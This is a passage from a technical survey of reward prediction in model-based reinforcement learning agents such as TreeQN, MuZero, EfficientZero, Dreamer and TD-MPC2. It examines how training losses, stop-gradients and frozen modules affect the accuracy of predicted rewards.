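The gain in Seaquest is far too large to come from extra parameters alone, given how little the larger DQN improved. But TreeQN differs from both baselines in its architecture as well as its reward loss, and only the experiment with the weights separates the two effects. That experiment covered only the game with the largest gain. The benefit also depended on the learning method. ATreeC, trained with the same auxiliary loss, scored 1,734 in Seaquest at depth 1, the same as its baseline without a tree. The researchers attribute this to the agent stopping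 exploration too early, which better reward predictions wouldn't fix.

The loss might also have raised the score by making the encoder keep information about what earns points, even if the reward predictions stayed poor. The predictions' accuracy would have been easy to check in the paper's other test environment, where an agent pushes boxes around an 8 × 8 grid. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a goal and loses 0.2 for moving onto an obstacle, so the true reward of every move can be calculated from the picture.

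### How tightly the loss holds the reward

In TreeQN, the reward module receives gradients from both losses. Suppose the rest of a depth-1 tree can't reach the right total and leaves a gap of $e$, perhaps because the value layer is linear and can't represent the true values. If only the predicted reward $\hat r$ can move, it minimizes $(\hat r - r - e)^2 + \eta_r (\hat r - r)^2$, where $r$ is the true reward. The solution is

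$$\hat r - r = \frac{e}{1+\eta_r}.$$

Without a loss on predicted rewards, the reward module absorbs the whole error. It still absorbs half with the weight of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues chose for this loss. A weight of 10 would reduce its share to an eleventh, but larger weights leave more of the error in the action value, which the agent uses to choose actions.

The Q-learning loss and the reward loss can both reach zero if a component other than the reward module compensates for the error. The reward loss then moves the compensation out of the reward module. The soft maximum is one source of error. Suppose an agent takes action $a$ for no reward, then $b$ for a reward of 1, and can earn nothing afterwards. It could have taken $c$ instead of $b$, also for no reward, but it has never tried this. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting, $a$ should be worth 1. But if every reward and value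 in a depth-2 tree is correct, the tree values $a$ at only 0.73, the soft maximum of 1 and 0.

Training can close this gap without changing the predicted reward for $b$, by raising either the value after $b$ from 0 to 0.28 or the predicted reward for $c$ from 0 to 1. The reward loss is zero in both cases, because the agent took only $a$ and $b$. The value after $b$ initially receives a gradient about 13 times as large as the reward for $c$ does, so most of the error would probably go into the value. The output labelled "reward" would then still mostly fit its label, but the output labelled "value" would fit less well. If the error went into the reward for $c$ instead, the module would fail the transfer test, since its predicted rewards would give another planner no basis for preferring $b$.

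Most branches of a tree are action sequences the agent did not try. In the box-pushing task, with four moves and a tree of depth 3, the network predicts 84 rewards at every step, and the loss compares at most three of them with observations. The reward module may still generalize correctly to the untried branches, because all branches share it and the agent tries other moves on other visits. TreeQN's exploration helps with this early in training, when all actions are random, but the share of random actions falls to 5% over the first four million steps.

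The reward loss also leaves the latent state unconstrained. Farquhar and colleagues note that the network can use different regions of the latent space at different levels of the tree, and scaling the vectors to length 1 discourages this but does not prevent it. The same screen can therefore have different latent states when the agent observes it and when the agent predicts it during planning. Changing the reward module's output for the observed state might then have no effect on plans that pass through the predicted one.

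In the trained agents that Farquhar and colleagues inspected, the trees sometimes scored sensible sequences of actions above poor ones, but the agents frequently didn't follow the highest-scoring branches. This doesn't prove that the predictions were wrong, because an agent builds a new tree after every move, and the new tree reaches one step further, which can be a good reason to choose a different action. The researchers concluded that the trees were hard to interpret, and they had found no effective way to ground the components strongly without losing performance.

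### Internal rewards without real time steps

The predictron, an earlier system for predicting values, has no reward loss at all. Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016), in *The Predictron*, describe a network that starts from an encoded observation and takes $k$ internal steps. Each step produces a new latent state, a reward and a discount factor, and the network adds them up with a final value $v^k$:

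$$g^k = r^1 + \gamma^1 \big( r^2 + \gamma^2 ( \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} ( r^k + \gamma^k v^k ) \cdots ) \big)$$

Training compares only these totals with the true return. One internal step may cover many real steps, and its reward may be larger than any single real reward. A loss like TreeQN's can't be defined here, because no particular observed reward corresponds to a given internal step.

In one experiment, the predictron had to predict the path that a fixed policy would take through a 13 × 13 maze. It was trained only on completed paths, but it built up its prediction from the starting position, often adding several moves in one internal step. Predictions in mazes and in a simulated game of pool became much worse when the researchers fixed the internal rewards at 0 and the discounts at 1. Structuring a prediction as a sum of rewards is therefore useful even when those rewards don't correspond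 to real ones. Silver and colleagues also used the predictions to choose the opening shot at pool, and the chosen shots pocketed 27 balls in 50 games, compared with 10 for an ordinary network of the same depth. But the predictron itself has no actions to compare, and it can only predict what happens under a given policy.

### A reward output that planning doesn't train

*Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) also plans with a tree in a latent space, but it trains on the actions the agent actually took, so each predicted step corresponds to a real one. At each step, it compares the predicted reward, discount (how long the action lasts) and value with targets. The value prediction doesn't include the predicted reward, so the value loss never adjusts the reward module's own output layers. The network builds a tree to choose actions and compute targets, but sends no gradients through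 it.

Unlike TreeQN's, this reward output is trained only on the observed reward, so it has nothing to compensate for. It still shares its encoder and transitions with the value predictions, and those shared parts could lose information the reward output needs.

Oh and colleagues also roughly measured what reward prediction gains, using a grid task where each collected item gives a reward of 2 and each step costs 0.2. When their agent looks only one step ahead, it is essentially a DQN that splits its action value into reward, discount and next value, with losses on each. This version earned an average reward of 8.94, compared with 8.66 for the DQN and 9.29 for the version that plans five steps ahead. In a random version of the task, the split made no difference (7.84 against 7.85), while five-step planning raised the average to 8.11. Most of the benefit in these tests came from planning with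 the predictions.

To cover actions the agent had not tried, the researchers trained the reward and discount outputs on another million transitions from a random policy. This made the outputs less biased towards the agent's own behavior and slightly improved performance. TreeQN could also use this simple remedy, though random actions rarely reach situations that require a long sequence of good ones.

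Value prediction networks scored 5,628 in Seaquest even when averaged over only their best five runs, well below TreeQN's 9,302. Farquhar and colleagues attribute part of TreeQN's advantage to training through the same tree the agent uses to act. But their plain DQN also outscored the value prediction network in several games, so differences in training setup account for some of the gap.

### Grounding the latent state

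TreeQN's failed state loss has a known weakness. If the encoder maps every screen to the same vector, predicting the next latent state is trivial. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, analyze when such losses work, and show why it can help to block the gradient through the target. They also prove that if the latent predictions and all the action values are correct, the expected reward follows by subtraction:

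$$r(z,a) = Q(z,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[ \max_{a'} Q(z',a') \big]$$

So in principle, a network with good latent predictions doesn't need a reward loss to contain information about rewards. But the theorem implies only that someone could calculate the reward from other outputs. A module labelled "reward" could still output something else, such as the 10.9 in the earlier example.

State losses have since worked much better than they did in TreeQN. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) added one to MuZero, which already trains on observed rewards, and blocked the gradient through the target. After two hours of play in each of 26 games, the agent's average score was 1.94 times the human level with the state loss and 0.88 times without it. A decoder trained to reconstruct the screen from latent states worked for current states in both versions, but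 for imagined future states it worked only in the version with the state loss. When the network was trained on rewards and values alone, its imagined states had drifted away from its encodings of real ones. The state loss may have helped so much because the agent had far less data than TreeQN.

Ye and colleagues also measured the error of reward predictions on new data, which the Seaquest experiment did not. On recorded games of Pong, a module trained to predict the reward of each step fitted its training data better than one trained to predict the running total of rewards, but did much worse on new data when looking five steps ahead. It is easy to predict that a player will miss the ball, but hard to predict exactly when they will lose the point. A low reward loss in training is therefore weak evidence that a module predicts rewards accurately, even for the actions an agent tends to take.

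### Training the branches nobody tried

Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021) later worked on the untried branches in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*. They had an agent simulate new sequences of actions and trained its model and values to agree with each other along them. Agreement alone is a risky goal, because predicting zero reward and zero value everywhere is perfectly consistent. When the updates could change every component, the agent performed badly, and the researchers suspect that it had moved towards such a solution.

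The version that worked best treats the predicted reward plus the next value as a fixed target, so this loss changes the transitions and values but not the reward module, which learns only from observed rewards. Across Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and five Atari games, this version learned faster than the baseline in all but one. Replaying the actions the agent had taken worked considerably worse than imagining new ones, so the benefit came from branches that ordinary grounding doesn't cover.

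The method spreads whatever the reward module contains, including its errors. When the researchers added noise to the initial reward estimates in small random environments, the benefit of the updates shrank faster than that of a standard method that changes only the values, because the reward errors also got into the transitions.

### Searching deeper

A full tree grows exponentially with depth, so TreeQN can look only a few steps ahead. Mittal and Lee (2024), in *Differentiable Tree Search Network*, replaced the full tree with a search that expands one latent state at a time. The search scores each candidate by adding its predicted value to the predicted rewards on the path to it, then samples one with a probability that rises with its score. Training uses a reward loss and a state loss.

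The compared agents were trained on 1,000 recorded runs of a robot leaving a hall with two exits. One exit was closed in the harder test.

| | Two exits | One exit |
|---|---|---|
| DQN-style network | 94.5% | 47.1% |
| TreeQN, depth 2, with reward loss | 95.4% | 51.8% |
| Same search, parts trained separately | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| Differentiable tree search | 99.0% | 99.3% |

The reward loss helped TreeQN little in the changed hall. When the researchers removed both extra losses from the new network, it still succeeded in 91.1% of runs with one exit, so its deeper search accounts for most of the improvement over TreeQN. Because they removed the losses together, the contribution of the reward loss is unknown.

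Joint training also made the search more robust. When Mittal and Lee raised the number of expansions from 10 to 50 after training, the jointly trained system's success rate with one exit rose slightly to 99.6%, while that of the system with separately trained parts fell from 86.9% to 80.4%. They say that joint training compensates for the model's inaccuracies, so here too a high success rate doesn't show that the individual components are accurate.

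The new search also uses the predicted reward to help decide which latent state to expand. Training can therefore raise the predicted reward wherever expansion improves the final estimate, even if the task gives no reward there. Removing the part of the gradient that trains these choices lowered success from 99.3% to 97.7%, so that part does affect what the network learns. The reward loss counteracts such increases in predicted reward only along the recorded actions.

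Other successors keep the tree but change how training uses it. *Policy Gradient with Tree Expansion* (2023) replaces the scores in a softmax policy with scores for whole imagined trajectories, which include their cumulative reward. It proves that the noise in the policy's gradient shrinks exponentially with trajectory length. *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026) adds a search to ordinary Q-learning when the agent acts. The search samples a few actions from the policy and a few outcomes for each from a world model, and keeps the tree shallow so that prediction errors don't build up.

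*Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* (2026) first trains an encoder and a transition model to predict the next latent state, then freezes both while it optimizes the network that generates actions.

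## How far can the reward predictions of a MuZero agent be trusted?

DeepMind's MuZero agent can mispredict rewards because its training data cover only what the agent does, and because most of the latent states that its reward output receives during planning are themselves predictions. Like TreeQN, MuZero trains its reward output jointly with its other parts. In TreeQN, the loss on action values can pull the predicted rewards away from the observed ones, but none of MuZero's losses has this effect.

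### Three networks and three losses

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built the agent from three networks:

- The representation network turns past observations into a latent state.
- The dynamics network takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state.
- The prediction network takes a latent state, and outputs its value and a policy prior, which gives each action a probability.

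Before each move, MuZero searches a tree of imagined action sequences. Each simulation follows the tree from the current position to its edge and adds one latent state there. It then updates the estimated value $Q$ of every action on the way, using the predicted rewards along the path and the predicted value at its end. At each branching point, the simulation takes the action with the highest score:

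$$Q(z,a) + c\; p(a|z)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

Here $z$ is the latent state, $p$ is the policy prior, $N$ counts earlier visits and $c$ is a number that grows very slowly. An action with a low prior gets few visits unless its $Q$ is high. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, the agent picks a move according to how often the search visited each one.

No gradient passes through this search. Training instead takes a recorded stretch of play, encodes its first position, and applies the dynamics network to the actions the agent really took, for five steps in the original experiments. It then adds up three losses over the steps $k$ (along with a penalty on large weights):

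$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k \Big[\, \ell^r(\hat r_k, u_k) + \ell^v(\hat v_k, G_k) + \ell^p(p_k, \pi_k) \,\Big]$$

The reward target $u_k$ is the observed reward. The policy target $\pi_k$ is the share of visits that each action received in the search. The value target $G_k$ is the final result in board games. In Atari games, it is the sum of several observed rewards and the search's estimate of what follows. Of the three targets, only the reward target always comes entirely from the environment.

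The latent state has no training target of its own. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that it has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". It only has to support the predictions of reward, value and policy, and the gradients of all three losses shape it.

This design removes two sources of false rewards that some earlier planners had. As in value prediction networks, a false reward can't reduce the value loss, and no gradient favors a false reward for improving the search's play. The remaining question is how accurately the reward output predicts rewards.

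### Comparing predicted with real rewards

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured this on three tasks. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout, although their table of settings lists only ten random seeds for Breakout. All three tasks were deterministic and fully observable, the setting MuZero was designed for.

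From a given state, the researchers ran the same $n$ actions in the real environment and in the learned model, then compared the total rewards:

$$\text{error} = \Big|\, \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_k - \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k \hat r_k \,\Big|$$

They call this the value prediction error, although it does not use the learned value function. The model receives only the first state and has to predict the rest, so the measure tests the rewards the agent predicts when it relies on its learned transitions.

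The measure can miss errors in individual rewards. If the model predicts a reward two steps late, the totals still match (apart from discounting) once the horizon covers both the actual and predicted steps. For a whole policy, He and colleagues average over action sequences before taking the absolute value, so an overestimate on one sequence can also cancel an underestimate on another.

He and colleagues first tested each agent's model on the agent's own behavior, over horizons no longer than the training sequences (10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). The errors were close to zero at short horizons and grew steadily at longer ones. Grimm and colleagues had linked MuZero's loss to value equivalence, but He and colleagues conclude that the trained models are not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected their data.

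The second test covered all 256 possible action sequences from each state, with eight steps per sequence in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose, in all three tasks and throughout training. This pattern became clearer as training went on, possibly because the agents' behavior became more predictable.

Many of those 256 sequences are ones no sensible agent would choose, so errors on them might not matter. He and his colleagues therefore also used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the later, better policies. These errors are more serious because a planner can't discover a better policy if its model mispredicts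 that policy's rewards. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where different policies may earn similar rewards in five steps. Over 50 steps, the errors were much larger in all three tasks and the mismatch was easier to see.

### Searching without the policy prior

He and colleagues then tested whether the models could support planning on their own. They replaced the value network in the search with random continuations inside the model, so predicted rewards were the only evidence about which actions were good. One version of the search kept the policy prior, and the other gave every action the same prior.

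Without the policy prior, the search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than the same search with the true model. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Adding the prior made performance much better in all three tasks.

This is close to a transfer test, since it gives MuZero's predicted rewards to a planner that searches differently. The test was severe because the search could look up to 128 steps ahead in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, while the models had trained on sequences of 10 and 5 steps. The failure shows that the predictions can't guide a long search from scratch, but they may still be useful at shorter range. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's model matched a perfect model in Go, even with about a hundred times the search time used in training. However, Go has no reward before the end of the game, so that result is little evidence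 about the reward output.

The policy prior helps partly by keeping the search where the model is accurate. He and colleagues measured the model's error in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps, using the sequences that the search had simulated. The error was smaller when the search used the policy prior than when it gave all actions the same prior probability. The predicted rewards in a normal MuZero agent's search are therefore more reliable than the same network's predictions in general, because the prior makes the search rarely simulate unfamiliar actions.

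### Why unfamiliar actions have worse predictions

In Cart Pole, good behavior can leave the reward output untrained. The agent earns 1 for every step until the pole falls. A skilled agent hardly ever drops the pole, so nearly all its recent data show a reward of 1, and a module that always outputs 1 would have almost no loss. Suppose a bad sequence of eight pushes topples the pole after six steps. The true total is 6, but such a module predicts 8. A search without a prior would score this sequence the same as a good one.

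Search also tends to select actions whose estimates are too high. If 10 actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 1.5 on average. With 100 actions, it is 2.5. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), a paper on planning with video models, warns that scoring more candidate actions makes over-optimism more likely, especially for actions that are rare in the training data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* describes the same problem in gradient-based planners. Their action sequences lead the model into parts of the latent space that were rare or absent in training, where even small errors accumulate.

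An agent that keeps learning can correct some of these errors. If the predicted reward for an action is too high, the search favors the action, the agent tries it, and the observed reward corrects the prediction. If the predicted reward is too low, the agent avoids the action and collects no data about it. Random noise in the prior during training makes the agent try some of these actions, but not long sequences of them. We would therefore expect most lasting errors to be underestimates. He and colleagues report only the size of the errors, so we can't confirm this from their results.

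A standard tree search also has no way to mark a prediction as unreliable. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Vadocz et al., 2022) adds an estimate of the uncertainty that comes from limited data and carries it through the search. The agent uses this estimate to explore, so it collects training data on actions it predicts poorly. It solved versions of a hard exploration task that ordinary MuZero agents practically could not.

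### Two sources of error

A predicted reward can be wrong because the model has imagined the wrong latent state, or because the reward output gives the wrong number for the right one. Let $z_k$ be the latent state after $k$ predicted steps, and let $h(s_k)$ be the encoding of the state that the real environment would be in by then. The error in one reward is the sum of two parts:

$$\hat r(z_k,a_k) - r_k = \underbrace{\hat r(z_k,a_k) - \hat r(h(s_k),a_k)}_{\text{from the latent state}} + \underbrace{\hat r(h(s_k),a_k) - r_k}_{\text{from the reward output}}$$

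Suppose the ball in Breakout hits a brick on the fourth step, for a reward of 1. The model's latent state no longer tracks the ball, so the model predicts 0, but it would have predicted 0.9 from the encoded screen. The total error is −1, of which −0.9 comes from the latent state and −0.1 from the reward output.

At the first step, the latent state encodes a real state, so the first part of the error is zero. The tiny errors at the shortest horizons therefore suggest that MuZero's reward output is accurate on real states while the agent behaves as usual. For unlikely actions, He and colleagues tested only sequences of four or eight steps, where the measured error combines both parts.

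Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, came closest to separating them. They trained agents on two board games and three Atari games, and tracked the errors in latent states, values and (for the Atari games) rewards along the same predicted sequences. The errors generally grew with the number of predicted steps, and were larger on positions from early in training, which had become unfamiliar to the final network. But the paper reported reward errors for predictions made five steps ahead or from the start of the game, not for those made directly from an encoded screen.

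Neither study measured the transitions and the module labelled "reward" separately along the same sequences. Researchers who have the real environment could easily do this by playing out a sequence of actions, encoding every state along the way, and comparing the reward output with the observed reward at each step. This would show whether the failures on unfamiliar actions come mainly from the transitions or from the reward module.

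### Latent states that leave the map

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) gives direct evidence that predicted latent states drift. The researchers trained small agents on the control tasks Cart Pole and Mountain Car. Some of the latent states had only four numbers, so the researchers could plot them in three dimensions with little loss. They encoded every state of a successful run and compared the resulting path with the one that the dynamics network predicted from the first state and the same actions. The two paths separated, and the predicted one often ran through a completely different region of latent space.

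This drift doesn't by itself make the predicted rewards wrong. The reward loss applies to predicted latent states as well as encoded ones, so the network can learn correct outputs in both regions. But what it learns in one region may not carry over to the other. De Vries and colleagues also tested agents that could see the true state only once every several steps. All of them still solved Mountain Car when they saw it every tenth step, despite the drift. (The reward in that task is −1 on every step until the car reaches the goal, so this was mainly a test of keeping track of the car.)

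They tried two extra losses to reduce the drift. One is a state loss like TreeQN's, but with the gradient blocked through the real state's encoding. The other trains a decoder to reconstruct the real state from the predicted one. Neither helped in Cart Pole, but both sped up learning in Mountain Car, especially the first. An agent trained with the first loss was the only one that kept solving Mountain Car with up to 200 steps between observations, although this was a single run.

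Later agents made a loss of the first kind standard. Ye and colleagues added this state loss in EfficientZero, their version of MuZero for limited data, and it contributed more to that agent's score than any other change. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) keeps the loss and extends the method to continuous control. *UniZero* (2024) argues that accumulated errors in MuZero's latent states do the most harm in tasks that depend on events long past. The related agent in *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) trains each predicted latent state to match the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and still trains the reward output on observed rewards. He and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to agents like these, whose extra losses give the latent state a target, and leave open how such agents would do on the same tests.

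Training the latent state to match a target can introduce errors of its own if the environment is random. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, point out that a model that always predicts a single next state minimizes such a loss by predicting the average encoding. The value of an average state equals the average value only if the value function is linear in the latent state, and the same is true of rewards. If a ball goes left or right with equal probability, the average encoding may resemble a ball in the middle, and the reward output may predict a catch that never happens.

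Models that sample their next state avoid this averaging, but Voelcker and colleagues prove that MuZero's usual value loss then favors models whose predicted values vary too little. They propose a correction, which clearly improved results on simulated humanoid robots and made less difference on simulated dogs. Their tests on small random environments don't show how well a learned reward output would do, because they used the true reward function.

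Theory is still at an early stage for MuZero's original approach, in which the latent state has no training target. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies this approach in linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, where a model can learn its latent dynamics by predicting costs.

### Rewards that are hard to time

The reward output can also be wrong when the latent state is good. *DreamSmooth* (2023) reports that reward models in several agents with learned world models miss many rare rewards. This happened even in Crafter, a deterministic and fully observable survival game, where the model failed to predict most of the 24 kinds of reward. The paper attributes this to the squared error, which penalizes predicting a reward at the wrong time. Suppose a reward of 1 is equally likely to arrive on any of ten steps. Predicting 1 on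 a single step chosen at random has an expected total loss of 1.8, predicting 0 throughout has a loss of 1, and predicting 0.1 on every step has the lowest possible loss, 0.9. These last predictions add up to the right total, so a test that compares only totals, as He and colleagues' does, would find no error even though the prediction for every step is wrong.

Guei and colleagues saw timing errors in MuZero itself. In Pong, the reward error spiked regularly because the model predicted points at different times from when they were scored.

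EfficientZero handles the problem by training the module to predict the running total of discounted rewards since the start of the imagined sequence, rather than the reward for each step. Ye and colleagues call this total the value prefix. An LSTM reads the predicted latent states in order and updates the total, which resets to zero after every five steps. When the researchers went back to predicting each reward separately, the average score over 26 Atari games fell from 1.94 times the human level to 1.48. They report that the totals help most in games with rare rewards and early in training.

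The output no longer means "reward for this action in this state". If $G_k$ is the predicted total after $k$ steps, then the reward for the $k$-th step is

$$\hat r_k = \frac{G_k - G_{k-1}}{\gamma^{k-1}}.$$

If each total can be off by 0.1, the difference can be off by 0.2. The LSTM's output also depends on the earlier steps in the imagined sequence, so it can predict different rewards for the same latent state and action.

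Editing such a module needs extra care. Suppose someone adds 1 to the predicted total at the second step to make an event there more attractive. The reward for the second step rises by about 1, but the reward for the third step falls by about as much because the later total hasn't changed. Any plan that continues past the event therefore loses the bonus. To add a lasting reward, the editor would also have to raise every later total until the LSTM resets.

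EfficientZero's reward predictions aren't in game points either, because Ye and colleagues clip the rewards before training. Clipping usually limits rewards to between −1 and 1. Under that rule, a Breakout brick worth 7 points gives the same reward as one worth 1, so even a perfectly accurate reward module would give the planner no reason to prefer the 7-point brick.

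## What do stopped gradients and frozen modules protect?

Designers who want a reward module to keep its meaning can control which losses change it. The usual tool is the stop-gradient, written sg. It passes a number on unchanged when the network computes its output, but backpropagation treats that number as a constant:

$$\text{sg}(x) = x, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{sg}(x)}{\partial x} = 0$$

A stop-gradient blocks the gradient from one loss along one path, while freezing a module keeps every loss from changing its weights. In TreeQN, for example, the reward module can shift its prediction to offset part of an error in an action's value. If the Q-learning loss used $\text{sg}(\hat r)$ in place of $\hat r$, only the reward loss would train the prediction, and the best prediction would be the true reward however heavily that loss was weighted. The error would stay in the action value unless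 another component could correct it, so the agent might play worse.

Designers can also put a stop-gradient between the latent state and the reward module, so that the module learns from observed rewards without changing the encoder. A stop-gradient on the target of a state loss moves the prediction towards the encoding without moving the encoding towards the prediction.

Even a fully isolated reward module can stop measuring reward correctly if its inputs change, the agent's behavior makes its training data one-sided, or a search finds inputs that the module scores too highly.

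### Which losses change which parts

Two further families of agents rely heavily on stop-gradients. One is the Dreamer family, whose agents learn a world model and train a policy on sequences that the model generates. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which uses predicted rewards during training but doesn't look ahead when it acts. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft entirely from recordings.

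The other family plans at every step. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) introduces an agent for controlling simulated robots. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control in the mid-2020s.

The table lists the losses that can change each part of six systems.

| | Reward module | Encoder | Transitions | Where gradients stop |
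|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration network | Action loss | No separate encoder | Action loss | Nowhere inside the planner |
| TreeQN | Q-learning and reward losses | Q-learning and reward losses | Q-learning and reward losses | At the Q-learning target |
| MuZero | Reward loss; value and policy losses in shared layers | Reward, value and policy losses | Reward, value and policy losses | At the search |
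| DreamerV3 | Reward loss | Reconstruction, reward, episode-end, latent prediction and value losses | The same, but only latent prediction trains the final predictor | On each side of the latent prediction loss in turn |
| Dreamer 4 | Reward loss, then frozen | Reconstruction loss, then frozen | Video prediction, then also action and reward losses, then frozen | Between training phases |
| TD-MPC2 | Reward loss | Latent prediction, reward and value losses | Latent prediction, reward and value losses | At the target latent state; the policy loss changes only the policy |

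In the networks of Tamar et al. and Farquhar et al., a loss on actions or action values can directly change the reward output. In the other four systems, only observed rewards train the output itself. TD-MPC2 doesn't need a stop-gradient for this, because its value targets use the observed reward instead of the predicted one. Gradients from the value loss therefore don't reach the reward module's weights, although the value loss does change the latent states that the module receives.

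DreamerV3 uses its latent prediction loss twice. One version stops the gradient at the encoding, so the prediction moves towards the encoding. The other stops it at the prediction, so the encoding becomes easier to predict. The second has a tenth of the first one's weight, because a strong push towards predictability could make the encoder discard fine details. The entry for value losses comes from an experiment in which Hafner and colleagues stopped value gradients from shaping the latent states. The paper's equation for the value loss lists only the value network's parameters.

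The inputs of each component also matter, especially for editing. A multitask TD-MPC2 agent learns a vector for each task and feeds it to all five of its components. Hansen and colleagues found that tasks with similar bodies and objects had more similar vectors than tasks with similar goals. Replacing the vector to change the agent's goal can therefore also change how the model predicts movement. In Dreamer 4, the reward and policy outputs can use everything the world model represents, but the parts that predict future images have no access to the task. Changing the task therefore changes the predicted rewards but not the predicted physics for a given sequence of actions.

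### Does the encoder need reward gradients?

In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues tested whether DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, needs reward gradients to learn useful latent states. They trained two versions on 55 Atari games, one with the reward gradients stopped before they reached the latent states and one with the image gradients stopped there. In both versions, the reward module still learned from observed rewards.

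| | Average share of the human record, capped at 1 | Median score (professional gamer = 1) | Games better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gradients | 0.25 | 1.64 | – |
| Reward gradients stopped | 0.24 | 1.68 | 15 / 22 / 18 |
| Image gradients stopped | 0.01 | 0.04 | 3 / 51 / 1 |

Stopping the reward gradients made little difference in a typical game, but without the image gradients the agent learned almost nothing. The paper suggests that latent states not shaped by past rewards may generalize better to new situations, which would explain why the agent improved in 15 games when the reward gradients were stopped. Stopping them did lower the mean score relative to the gamer from 11.33 to 6.18, but a few games dominate that average, so the median and the capped score are better guides.

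For Dreamer, this result suggests that isolating the encoder from reward gradients does little harm. The encoder can learn from images alone, and its latent states can still be used to predict useful rewards. However, the experiment measured game scores, not the accuracy of the predicted rewards. Isolation may also do more harm when rewards depend on something small in the image. DreamerV2 did unusually badly at Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that image reconstruction gave too little weight to the ball, which occupies a single pixel. A reward gradient could train the encoder to represent the ball.

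The result doesn't carry over to every planner. The MuZero agents of Schrittwieser and colleagues play Atari games well without reconstructing images, even in a version limited to the same 200 million frames. Value and policy gradients, which DreamerV2 blocks, give the agents' latent states another source of information about what matters in a game.

DreamerV3 showed the same pattern as DreamerV2 on a more varied set of 14 tasks. Its performance depended mainly on reconstruction gradients, while reward and value gradients helped on some tasks.

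### A frozen module with moving inputs

Freezing a reward module fixes its weights, but the reward it gives an object also depends on the encoder. Suppose a frozen module takes the dot product of the latent state and $w = (1, 0)$. The encoder represents an apple as $(1, 0)$ and a stone as $(0, 1)$, so the module outputs 1 for an apple and 0 for a stone. If later training swaps the two codes, the same weights give 1 for a stone and 0 for an apple.

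The other components needn't resist such a change. If an invertible matrix $M$ changes every latent state from $z$ to $Mz$, a trainable layer with weights $W$ can switch to $WM^{-1}$ and produce the same output as before:

$$(WM^{-1})(Mz) = Wz$$

The frozen module can't adapt when the codes drift from $z$ to $Mz$, so its output changes from $w \cdot z$ to $w \cdot Mz$. Even without a complete swap, rotating the codes by 30 degrees can change the outputs from 1 and 0 to 0.87 and 0.5.

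Training can also push the module's inputs in a particular direction. Suppose the agent picks between the apple and the stone by a softmax over the module's outputs, and an expert picks the stone, perhaps because it lies on the way to more apples that the planner can't see. The action loss can't change $w$, but its gradient passes through $w$ to the encoder. If the codes can move freely, one gradient step of size 1 changes the apple's code to $(0.27, 0)$ and the stone's to $(0.73, 1)$, so the frozen module now outputs more for the stone than for the apple. The encoder now holds the compensation that would otherwise have changed the reward module.

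The obvious remedy is to freeze the encoder as well, as Dreamer 4 does. In the first phase, it trains an encoder to reconstruct video frames, freezes it, and then trains a large transformer to predict the encoded video. In the second phase, the transformer also learns to predict actions and rewards from the recordings. In the third phase, Dreamer 4 freezes the transformer and the reward module and trains only the policy and value outputs on imagined sequences, so the reward prediction for a given latent state cannot change during that phase.

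They report that fine-tuning the whole transformer in the third phase helps slightly but takes more computation. Training must then keep using the losses on video, actions and rewards "to preserve their functions". This advice fits the apple example, since a continuing reward loss would correct the module as the codes changed. They don't report what happens to the reward predictions without that loss.

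The Minecraft results are encouraging evidence for the frozen module. Imagination training raised the agent's success in the real game, although the policy learned only from predicted rewards during that phase. The final agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes, compared with 11% for a vision-language model fine-tuned to imitate the same recordings. The agent also found a diamond in 0.7% of episodes. The results come close to passing the transfer test, but the policy began as an imitation of human players and training kept it near that starting point. A policy that behaved very differently might expose more errors.

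Freezing an encoder also prevents it from adapting when the world changes. It may encode an unfamiliar fruit the same way as an apple, and new data will not separate the two while the encoder stays frozen.

In TD-MPC2's fine-tuning experiment, Hansen and colleagues trained one network on 70 tasks, then fine-tuned it on each of 10 new tasks with no modules frozen and no data from the original tasks. After 20,000 steps, it scored about twice as well as a network trained from scratch. But no loss kept its reward predictions for the original tasks from changing, so a designer would have to check them before using them again.

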